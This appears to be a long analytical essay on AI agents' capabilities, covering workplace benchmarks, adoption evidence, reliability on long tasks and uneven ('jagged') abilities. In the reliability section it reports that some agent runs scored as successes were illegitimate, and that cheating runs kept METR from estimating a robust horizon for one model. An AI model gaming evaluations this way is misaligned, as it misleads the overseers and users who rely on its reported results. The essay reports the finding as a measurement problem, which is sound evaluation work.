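| RealWebAssist | Not given | | 12% (2025) |
| GDPval | Experts' work is the standard | | Just under 50% as good or better (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' work is the standard | | 2.5% (October 2025) |

### Why a whole job is harder than its parts

Part of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from the kind of product required. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which are close to what language models already produce. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require a video, a three-dimensional model or a playable game, and the projects are also longer. The rest of the gap has to do with what makes something a job.

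A job often begins with finding out what the customer wants. In the OSWorld task, the phrase "tracking things" is imprecise but has only one sensible meaning. A client who asks for a logo that looks "more modern" could mean many things, so a freelancer would send a rough sketch before spending a day on the final version. An agent in the Remote Labor Index can't check this way, because it delivers once and has nobody to ask. In GDPval, a professional has already worked out what is needed, written a clear brief and attached the right files, so a model that matches the expert from that point on has done only part of the expert's job.

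Most projects also require several applications. Turning an architect's floor plan into pictures for a brochure requires reading the measurements, building a model, choosing the materials, lighting the scene and exporting the images at the right size. If the agent misreads a five-metre wall as three metres, the mistake triggers no error message and carries through every later step. A person would probably notice it in the first picture, because the sofa would not fit in the room. An agent that makes its files by writing code may never look at the picture. The work that evaluators rejected in the Remote Labor Index was often incomplete or of poor quality, and some of the files were empty or would not open.

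A client can reject work for failing any one of many conditions, most of them unstated, whereas a scoring script checks only one or a few. Suppose a short advertising film has to satisfy six conditions, such as the right length, the current logo and no spelling mistakes, and an agent meets each with a probability of 90%. If the conditions are independent, the film is acceptable only 53% of the time. This rises to 74% at 95% per condition, and to 94% at 99%. A low completion rate for whole jobs can therefore rise quickly once the agent's work is nearly good enough. The 2.5% completion rate is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a film with one wrong logo counts as a failure even though a freelancer could correct it in ten minutes.

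The Key Update cites research in which agents performed better when developers had trained them to complement human workers than when they worked alone. A person working with an agent can answer its questions and notice things it misses.

These workplace scores are all more than a year old. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, and the best of them very probably complete more than six of the 240 freelance projects. But the most recent evidence, Hong's test at Epoch AI and Naam's estimates from company data, suggests that models still do worse on whole jobs than on short tasks, though the gap has narrowed. Naam estimates that the best models could dependably handle tasks of about ten minutes in real work, and half of the freelance projects took at least fifty times as long.

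Neither result comes from directly repeating the 2025 tests, and both come from organisations that do research and write software, so they may be a poor guide to how agents would perform in an insurance office. But together with the OSWorld scores, they make it unlikely that using the mouse and keyboard is still the main obstacle. Agents in 2024 often failed because they couldn't find the right button. The harder problems now seem to be knowing what the customer wants and recognising when the result is wrong.

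The 2026 Report seems to treat these as separate achievements. It includes four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In the scenario where progress slows, AI systems can do useful computer tasks and have limited dealings with people or services on a user's behalf. They become comparable to "human-level remote workers" only in the scenario where progress accelerates. By late 2026, four years early, agents arguably fit the first description, at least on short computer tasks. The freelance results better indicate how far they are from the second.

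### How much people were using agents

The reports' conclusions about real deployment rest on weaker evidence than their conclusions about what agents can do. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that people were deploying agents in limited ways. Four months later, in the 2026 Report, they described agents as "increasingly common across industries" and said that companies were deploying more of them.

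The main source for the later statements is a survey of 67 agents from December 2024, which records when each came out and what it is for. Most of them specialise in software engineering or computer use. The survey shows what developers were building, but it counts products, so an agent with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. It was also a year old by the Report's cutoff and predates Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, which are both on the Report's own list of agents. The other two sources for "increasingly common" are a McKinsey report and a survey by IBM and Morning Consult. Both have the star that marks industry sources, and McKinsey and IBM both sell AI services to companies.

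The Key Update cites a 2025 study by MIT NANDA, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that only 5% of task-specific generative AI systems and 40% of general-purpose language models successfully reached real-world production. These figures cover AI systems in general, many of which are not agents. The 5% also does not measure what the technology can do, because a company may abandon a system over its cost or because staff dislike it.

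Better evidence comes from programmers. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools every day. But a majority of respondents did not use the more agentic coding systems, and 47% somewhat or highly mistrusted AI tools. Agents work best in programming, so if most programmers were not using them in mid-2025, use in other offices was probably rarer.

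The 2026 Report's most impressive adoption figures do not measure the use of agents separately. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and the share of American workers who used general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. Both figures include people who ask a chatbot to improve an email. The figures for individual American industries, where reported use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, do not separate out agents either.

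The reports seem to conflict on whether agents can plan and book travel. The Key Update lists planning trips among the things people were already using agents for. The 2026 Report states that agents cannot yet plan and book travel, but it cites a 2024 Google DeepMind paper on the ethics of AI assistants, which predates most of the products in question. Elsewhere, the same Report describes Manus, a popular agent, as able to make online purchases. The 12% success rate in RealWebAssist suggests how all of this could be true. An agent that books the right trip one time in eight can have users and make a good demonstration, even if few people would trust it with a credit card.

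AI may have affected freelance work despite agents' low completion rates. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online platform where, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. No agent in early 2023 could have completed a freelance project from brief to delivery, but clients could have asked a chatbot for a draft and finished the work themselves.

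## Reliability on long tasks

A benchmark score shows roughly what share of tasks an agent can do. Before leaving an agent to work alone, an employer also needs to know how often it succeeds when it repeats the same task, and how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### Accuracy and consistency

The 2026 Report defines reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends. This definition covers failures as different as inventing court cases and misusing tools. For unsupervised work, a narrower definition is more useful, with reliability understood as how consistently a system succeeds at a task it can do, over repeated attempts and under changed conditions.

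Average accuracy does not measure consistency. Suppose two agents each score 80% on a benchmark. The predictable agent solves the same 80% of tasks on every attempt and always fails the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of success each time it attempts any task. A user who knows which tasks the predictable agent can do can give it those and do the others herself, but she has to check everything the erratic agent does.

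If researchers run each task once, both agents get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers have to repeat the tasks and count how often each agent succeeds every time and how often it succeeds at least once:

| | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all of six attempts | 80% | 26% |
| Tasks solved at least once in six attempts | 80% | Over 99.9% |

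Real agents fall somewhere between having the same chance of success on every task and always succeeding on some tasks while always failing on the rest. On METR's tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third, and it either always succeeded or always failed on the others. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only one task in 64. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it could not do at all, but on the mixed third, one success did not mean it would succeed again.

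METR's repeated runs start from identical conditions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead varies the names and numbers in 100 primary-school maths problems, with 50 versions of each that require the same reasoning. A predictable solver would get the same score on every version of the set. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst.

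### How small errors add up

Consistency matters more on long tasks because there are more chances to go wrong. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
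| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can complete tasks ten times as long with the same overall success rate. Long tasks can therefore become feasible quite suddenly, while scores on short tasks barely change.

The model's assumptions are too strict, though, because agents can notice and repair mistakes, as the shop's bug-fixing agent did when a test failed. If an agent gets 99% of steps right but catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programming suits agents partly because tests reveal many errors.

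One error can also cause others. An agent that misreads a file may base its next ten edits on the misreading, and its mistaken notes stay in the model's input at every later step. These later errors make no difference in the strict model, where the first mistake already ruins the task. They matter when repair is possible, because an agent that notices the first mistake late has to undo everything it built on it.

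The steps may not be independent either. Suppose an agent understands a task correctly in half of its attempts and gets 99.9% of steps right, but misunderstands it in the other half and gets 98.1% right. Its average per step is still 99%, but it completes 100 steps 53% of the time, compared with 37% if the steps were independent. Errors cluster in the attempts where it misunderstood the task, so more attempts have none. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict success on a long task.

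### Evidence from chained maths problems

The 2025 Report states that as problems require more steps of reasoning, AI systems' error rate rises faster than it would if the error rate per step were constant. It cites two studies from October 2024, both of which used primary-school maths.

One is *GSM-Symbolic*, which also made problems longer or shorter by adding or removing clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A longer version adds a third price, $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. The longest version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which makes it $18.

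Every model became less accurate as clauses were added, and overall the drops grew larger. If the error rate per step were constant, the drops should shrink slightly. A model that gets 95% of steps right would solve 81% of four-step problems, 77% of five-step problems and 74% of six-step problems. However, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a clause does not always add exactly one step. A conditional discount may also be harder than another price, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

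The other study, *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024), has a cleaner design. It joins 1,200 pairs of ordinary questions so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one pair, a model must work out how many female unicorns live in Scotland (six), then use that number as the size of a locker in a puzzle about three lockers. If a model gets 90% of the first questions and 90% of the second questions right when they are asked separately, and its errors are independent, it should solve 81% of the pairs.

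Most models scored lower than predicted. The shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large in cheap models as in the expensive models from the same families. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, solved over 80% of a set of competition-level problems but fewer than 60% of the primary-school pairs. Models often overlooked details in the follow-up question even after answering the opening question correctly. An unrelated opening question had little effect on scores, so models seem to have trouble using an earlier result, not just reading a longer prompt.

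This is good evidence that errors are not independent, but it comes from chains of two questions and is weakest for the best models of 2024. Bengio's statement about general-purpose AI as a whole is broader than the evidence. Neither study tested agents, which can run a program and find out that an answer is wrong.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, a study from September 2026, found a similar weakness in harder maths. It tested whether models could reach each milestone in a solution separately, and whether they could solve the whole problem when given a list of the milestones, either alone or with their answers. The most common gap in every model was that it could reach the milestones but could not solve the whole problem even with all this help, which happened in 33 to 48% of the families of problems. Models failed both the milestones and the whole problem despite the help in only 6 to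 16%.

A higher success rate per step would not have fixed the most common failure, because the models already had the correct intermediate answers. The models in the study, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were much less capable than the best models of September 2026, so the percentages may be much lower for the strongest systems.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the idea of compounding errors to agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Real tasks have no obvious number of steps, so he used minutes of human working time instead. If an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every such minute, its success rate falls by half each time the task grows by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive material decays. That fixed amount is the agent's 50% time horizon, h, and its chance of success on a task of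 length t is:

success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Under the model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The newer figures in this table, from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, come from METR's data file as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*:

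| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
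| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

Every ratio is below 0.32. Agents fail more often on short tasks, and succeed more often on very long ones, than the half-life model predicts.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which allows the chance of going wrong to change during a task. The formula becomes (1/2)^((t/h)^κ), where κ is 1 if that chance is constant and less than 1 if it falls during the task. According to *On economics of ASI agents*, Hamilton's estimates of κ for leading models are about 0.6 to 0.9. These values imply ratios between 0.15 and 0.28, a range that includes every model in the table except Claude Opus 4.6.

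Ord has since accepted that agents probably do not have a constant half-life. On a task four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts 6% success, while a model with a κ of 0.6 predicts 20%. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, they predict 93% and 84% respectively.

METR's data can't show whether an agent becomes safer to trust once it has worked for an hour without going wrong, because METR records only whether the finished work passes, not when an attempt went wrong. Ord's original paper gives another possible explanation for the slow decline in success rates, which is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Averaging easy and hard tasks produces the same decline even if the chance of failure stays constant within each task. GPT-5's results make this explanation quite plausible, since it always solved many of the tasks and never solved many others.

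People's success rates decline even more slowly than models' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. *The Half-Life Tax* gives a κ of about 0.37 for people, well below the values for leading models. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but METR's figures also combine stronger and weaker workers, which would also make the decline look slower.

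The curve fitting also affects the ratios. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled to over two hours. Its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though the agent would have been strictly better.

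That change alone would raise the model's ratio from 0.10 to almost 0.25. METR also found that a curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The differences between models in the table are therefore probably mostly noise and poor evidence that one developer's agents are more consistent than another's.

### What the reports concluded

Every edition concluded that agents were unreliable on tasks with many steps, but the evidence changed. The Interim Report based this conclusion on low scores in tests of complex work. The 2025 Report added evidence from chained maths problems and concluded that AI systems "cannot be relied upon for complex problems".

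In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues put the length of software tasks that agents could complete at just over two hours for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for an 80% success rate. Agents often lost track of their progress and could not reliably deal with unexpected inputs. The Report concluded that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible".

The same report also states that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", which is too strong unless "longer" means much longer than two hours. Its figures were soon out of date. By April 2026, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours, longer than the 50% horizon in the report. If an 80% success rate counts as reliable, agents could by then reliably do some software tasks that take a person an hour or two. The report's conclusion still looked right for uses that need a 99% success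 rate.

#### Reliability failures by agents

The 2026 Report's section on reliability treats agents as a special concern. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only when someone acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake before anyone sees it. Bengio and colleagues list a case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. They also list failures of short-term working memory, which would be especially damaging on long tasks. They consider reliability particularly important in financial services, energy management and scientific research.

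The reports document harms from failures of general-purpose AI as a whole, including medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses. The section does not specify how many of these involved agents. The argument that agents could cause greater harm is based more on what agents can do than on recorded accidents.

Using several agents can make reliability better or worse. In one of the report's examples, a lead agent divides a literature review among other agents, which can finish sooner by working in parallel. However, one agent's error can spread to the others. Agents that use the same underlying model may also make the same mistakes. An agent that checks another's work might then catch far fewer than nine errors in ten, which would remove much of the benefit of checking. Bengio and colleagues say evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited.

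Bengio and colleagues describe several remedies for agents' mistakes. Training models on difficult inputs, or having them look up information in a database before answering, should make mistakes rarer. Companies can catch mistakes more easily if they first try an agent in a restricted environment, where errors do no damage, and monitor how it uses tools and deals with other agents. Bengio and colleagues say that no combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical uses require. Systematic tests of agents' reliability were also few and not standardised, so a buyer could not easily compare products.

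### How reliable an agent has to be

A 50% success rate can be adequate if the results are quick to check, though retrying works well only if the agent is inconsistent. Suppose someone needs a spreadsheet formula that would take her 20 minutes to write, and she can check the agent's version within a minute. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt needs two attempts on average, so she spends two minutes checking and saves 18. An agent that consistently succeeds on half of such formulas and fails on the rest would keep failing on the same ones, so she should give up after an attempt or two.

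Irreversible actions require much higher reliability. An agent that pays 200 invoices a day with 99% accuracy makes two wrong payments a day. Suppose each correct payment saves the firm $5 of staff time and each wrong one costs $500. The agent breaks even only if it gets about 99% of payments right. The length of task an agent can complete 80% of the time doesn't show whether it meets that standard.

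METR's discussion of curve fitting mentions research suggesting that people also fail at trivial tasks, in about 0.5% to 1% of attempts. An agent's error rate should be compared with a person's, taking into account the safeguards around that person, such as a second signature on large payments.

A firm can also reduce the reliability it needs by changing what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent prepares payments and an employee approves them, the employee can catch a mistake before the money is sent. Checking takes the employee's time, though, and longer work takes longer to check. Someone can check a formula in a minute, but reviewing a month's programming could take days. *On economics of ASI agents* treats the cost of checking as the main economic constraint on agents under Hamilton's model. A 50% success rate on long tasks is therefore useful mainly when mistakes are easy to see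 in the finished product.

### Whether reliability has kept pace

METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the 50% horizon grew about 18-fold and the 80% horizon about 12-fold. The confidence interval for the newer model's 80% horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, so this difference is weak evidence that the 80% horizon grew more slowly.

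Reliability on tasks of a fixed length has improved a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about an even chance of completing a one-hour task. Based on a curve through the newer model's two horizons, its chance on the same task is about 91%. But users also give better agents longer tasks, and someone who always assigns work at the limit of what an agent can do will see failures as often as before. This may be why Bengio and colleagues wrote both that AI systems had generally become more reliable and that reliability remained a bottleneck.

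It is much less certain that horizons at very high reliability have grown as fast. METR expects a similar trend at 99% but has not measured it, and estimates differ widely between the models discussed above. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the 99% horizon is about 15 minutes under the half-life model but less than a minute with a κ of 0.6. METR's horizons also combine consistency with the range of tasks an agent can do. An 80% horizon could grow because an agent consistently solves tasks it previously couldn't, or because it more often solves tasks it could already do some of the time.

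Agents also sometimes appear to succeed without doing the task. According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 found that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. An unreliable agent can still be useful if users can quickly spot its failures and try again, but quick checks can miss a false success.

In June 2026 this problem prevented METR from producing a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published no 80% horizon for the model.

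## Uneven capabilities

An agent has a jagged capability profile when it performs well on some hard tasks but fails at others that people find easy. For example, an agent that can fix a bug in unfamiliar code may still misread a photograph of a clock.

Jaggedness means that an agent performs much better on some tasks than on others. An agent that does other tasks well but misreads every clock on every attempt is jagged but consistent. If it reads the same clock correctly four times out of five, it is inconsistent. If it reads one clock well but makes mistakes by the thirtieth in a row, it struggles with long tasks. Retrying can help with inconsistency, and splitting up the work can help with long tasks, but neither helps an agent that can't read clocks.

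The 2026 Report uses "jagged" more loosely. Its examples include failures at simple tasks such as counting objects, inconsistent answers to identical inputs, and trouble recovering from errors in longer workflows. A reader therefore can't tell from the word alone which of these problems to expect.

### Where the word comes from

The word "jagged" became common through an experiment on management consultants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper later published in a journal. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

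About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market. They had 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

The other half of the consultants advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand. This fell to 70.6% with GPT-4, and to 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting, an average drop of 19 percentage points. The answers consultants wrote with AI scored higher for coherence, which would make the wrong ones harder to catch.

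This experiment can't show how common such gaps are, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and adjusted them until some were within its abilities and others beyond them. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The more lasting result is that professionals working in their own field often failed to notice when the AI was leading them to a wrong answer.

The original "jagged frontier" described what people achieve with AI's help, and later writers applied the word "jagged" to AI itself. Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, and argues that a model can be very good on average yet hard to use if nobody can tell where the holes are. According to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

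### Examples in the three editions

The reports described AI capabilities as uneven before they called them "jagged". In the Interim Report, Bengio wrote of "uneven performance", with AI excelling in "some narrow domains" and struggling in others. The 2025 Report has almost the same sentence without "narrow", under a heading about "an uneven set of capabilities". By 2026, "jagged" appeared in the list of key developments at the front of the report.

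The Interim Report notes that a model trained on a sentence naming Olaf Scholz as Germany's ninth chancellor may still fail when asked who the ninth chancellor was, though for a person these are the same fact. It also describes a test in which models had to complete a common phrase with a new ending. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to fail, because they reproduced the phrase they had memorised.

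The 2025 Report kept the Scholz example and added one from school arithmetic. A problem asks how many apples are in two baskets of 20 and 30, and mentions that four of the apples are slightly small. The answer is still 50, but a model might subtract the four. The report cites two studies in which obviously irrelevant sentences greatly reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell by 17.5% for a preview version of OpenAI's o1. Some researchers concluded that such systems cannot reason logically, though the report notes that expert opinion was mixed.

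The 2026 Report lists counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among its examples of simple tasks that models fail. It also describes large differences in performance between cultures. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. All three editions list household robotics among the things AI could not do.

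### Which examples still hold in late 2026

How accurately models count objects depends on the pictures. The *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) from Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, uses photographs of everyday and industrial scenes. Models must count, for example, the capsules left in a blister pack or the workers standing or kneeling on a steel grid. In November 2026, several models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

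In the same month, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) reported that no model tested solved more than 27.5% of its counting questions, even with three attempts at each. Three people had to answer each question correctly before it entered the benchmark, and the researchers then removed questions that models could already solve reliably. The low scores therefore show that models fail some questions that are easy for people, but not that they fail most such questions.

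Kimi K2.6, the one model tested on both benchmarks, scored 57% in Roboflow's test and 13% in HumanSightBench's counting category, although HumanSightBench allowed it more attempts. Much of the difference in scores between the two benchmarks must therefore come from the questions.

Models are similarly uneven at spatial reasoning. In 2025, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* found that leading models performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. GPT-5.5 later scored 93.8% on an 80-question test by the technology company Snap, *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*. But it solved only nine of 85 problems in ActiveVision, a benchmark from *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026). One task is to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels along the way.

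| Test | Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roboflow | Counting objects in photographs | 92.8% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Not given |
| HumanSightBench | Counting questions that people find easy and models find hard | 27.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | All three checkers had to be right |
| Snap | Spatial reasoning | 93.8% (GPT-5.5) | Not given |
| ActiveVision | Scanning, tracing and comparing details in images | 10.6% (GPT-5.5) | 96.1% |

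AI models still had difficulty reading analogue clocks in early 2026. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model scored 50.1% on a test of this skill, compared with 90.1% for people.

The 2026 Report's statement that AI fails at some simple visual tasks therefore still holds, but "counting objects" is now too broad a description of those failures. The arithmetic example is older and less certain. Irrelevant sentences probably cause fewer errors now that models have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but when capabilities are uneven, it is unsafe to infer an easy ability from a hard one. The Scholz problem matters less for agents than for chatbots, since an agent with a search tool can look up the answer.

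### Why capabilities are uneven

#### Training data

The simplest explanation is that models do best at what their training data covers well. This fits an evaluation across 83 languages, cited by Bengio and colleagues, in which models did substantially worse in languages with few digital resources and in those that do not use the Latin alphabet. It also fits robotics, where collecting examples of physical actions usually requires running real robots, which is slower and more expensive than copying text from the internet.

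*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a limited amount of adjustment to a model. It proves that if the adjustments keep concentrating on certain abilities, the gains must differ between abilities by at least a certain amount. Improving one ability holds back others unless they share some underlying structure. The result applies to an idealised model of training and does not establish how much of the unevenness in real systems comes from this cause.

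Missing data is a less obvious explanation for models' trouble reading clocks, since clocks appear in a vast number of photographs. But few captions mention the time shown, so a model may have been trained on many pictures of clocks with little information about how to read them.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* tests a related possibility, that a model may only partly learn an intermediate skill while training on a task that uses it. The study used a small network and a task for which the researchers knew every required calculation. The network had to make predictions that depended partly on sums of numbers in its input. It learned to predict, but it computed the sums unevenly, and this caused some of its wrong predictions. The same may happen in large models, but nobody can yet check this as directly there because researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires.

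#### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best in fields such as maths and programming, where a program can check the answer. Developers can also use these checks to produce more training data, by having a model propose thousands of solutions and keeping only those that pass. Creative writing and strategic planning have no such check, and Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can build up when models train on their own output.

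The pattern of recent progress supports this explanation. The largest gains from models that reason step by step have been in maths, programming and science. Models' poor results on METR's tests of judgment fit it too. But progress is also easier to measure where answers are easy to check, so some progress elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

The number of eggs in a tray and the time on a clock are as easy to check as the answer to a maths problem, so a lack of checkable rewards can't explain the visual failures. Either developers have not made rewarding correct counting a priority, or something else makes counting hard to learn.

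#### Differences in perception

People examining a complicated picture keep moving their eyes to whatever they need to check next. A typical model converts the image once into a fixed sequence of numerical codes and reasons from those. In principle, it can still shift its attention between parts of the sequence as it reasons. Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision to test whether models do this well enough in practice.

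One program generated shapes, positions and paths at random, so that no short description of an image would be enough to answer the question. Another program then made the drawings look like photographs. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task, while three people averaged 96.1%. More reasoning barely narrowed the gap, which is good evidence that the models lacked visual information and not just reasoning time.

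The test is small, with five problems of each kind. It also predates GPT-6, and newer models may have improved considerably. On HumanSightBench's counting questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5%, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A weakness that shrinks this much between two models from the same company is unlikely to be a fixed limit of the technology, even if perception is the cause.

### Whether jaggedness depends on the human yardstick

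A pocket calculator can multiply eight-digit numbers but can't recognise a face. People don't call it jagged because they don't expect it to resemble a person. People would look just as uneven if they were judged against calculators, since they recognise faces instantly but need pen and paper for long multiplication.

On this view, jaggedness is a mismatch between AI's abilities and what people would expect based on human abilities. Dell'Acqua and colleagues define it in much this way. Bengio similarly warned in 2024 that AI and people have such different strengths that comparing them is often not very meaningful.

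The order in which children learn strengthens these expectations. Children can do some visual tasks years before they learn algebra, so adults think of those tasks as more basic. But models do not learn in that order, and there is no reason they should. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a set of such tasks on which most models did worse than three-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45%, between the three-year-olds' 40% and the six-year-olds' 65%.

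The other view is that unevenness is a real property of AI systems. The best evidence for this comes from pairs of nearly identical problems. A system can get a sum wrong when a sentence about small apples is added, or miss a fact about Olaf Scholz when a statement is turned into a question, even though the sum and the fact stay the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* points out that small changes in wording or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. A system that solves one version and fails the other is uneven, whether or not people find either version easy.

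Using humans as the standard therefore matters when comparing maths with counting eggs, but not when comparing two versions of the same sum. The 12% score on Ethiopian culture is less clear. Many Americans would probably do no better, so the result mainly surprises people who expect a model to know everything.

Even if AI capabilities are uneven only in comparison with people's, the mismatch has practical consequences. Companies designed most jobs for people, and they rarely write down the abilities that every employee has. For example, they do not list the ability to count boxes in a warehouse clerk's job description.

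### Whether a project fails at its weakest step

Suppose an agent has to restock a warehouse. It counts the boxes in photographs of the shelves, forecasts demand, compares suppliers and places an order. If it counts 40 boxes where there are 60, it will order the wrong amount, even if its forecast is excellent and it finds a good price.

The best argument that gaps limit what agents can do is that one weak skill can make a whole project likely to fail. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and the chance of success at each step is independent of the others. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps but only 30% of the time at the tenth would complete the project about 27% of the time. Perfecting the nine strong skills would raise this to just 30%, but improving the weak one to 90% would raise it to about 82%.

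The agent's average success rate per step is 92%. An agent with that rate on every step would complete the project 44% of the time, more often than the uneven agent. Such unevenness is one reason scores in maths and programming can rise quickly while the number of finished projects rises slowly.

The opposing argument is that an agent does not have to do every step itself. The warehouse could use barcode scanners instead of counting boxes in photographs, or an employee could count the boxes and leave the rest to the agent. If either method made the weak step 99% reliable, the agent would complete the ten-step project about 90% of the time.

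Many computer tasks also don't require the skills that models are weak at, so those weaknesses don't limit agents on them. The strongest agents have passed the human score on OSWorld's ordinary computer tasks, even though models have done badly at tracing ropes.

However, tools have so far only partly closed the gap in visual ability. Zhang and colleagues also tested coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs. These agents solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the problems. They improved most on tasks that a program could do reliably, but still had trouble following paths. They often failed to notice when their programs had gone wrong, because noticing required looking carefully at the picture.

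People do not automatically fill the gaps in an AI's abilities either, because they first have to know which steps it does badly. Most consultants did the brand analysis correctly without AI, but access to GPT-4 made them worse at it. An introduction to prompting did not solve the problem.

The weakest-step argument is therefore most convincing when an agent does a whole job alone, especially in a setting designed for people. It is much less convincing once a company has found the gap in the agent's abilities and can reorganise the work around it, so undiscovered gaps are the more serious obstacle.

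### Predicting one ability from another

Exams for people rely on abilities going together. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam can almost certainly count the tablets in a packet, so examiners don't test for it. AI systems can also pass these exams, but a hospital that wanted a model to count tablets would have to test its counting separately.

An agent's mistake on a simple task is equally poor evidence that it can't do a difficult or dangerous one. Claude Fable 5 solved three of ActiveVision's 85 problems while leading most rankings for reasoning and programming. Anyone who had judged it by the visual test would have badly underestimated it as a programmer.

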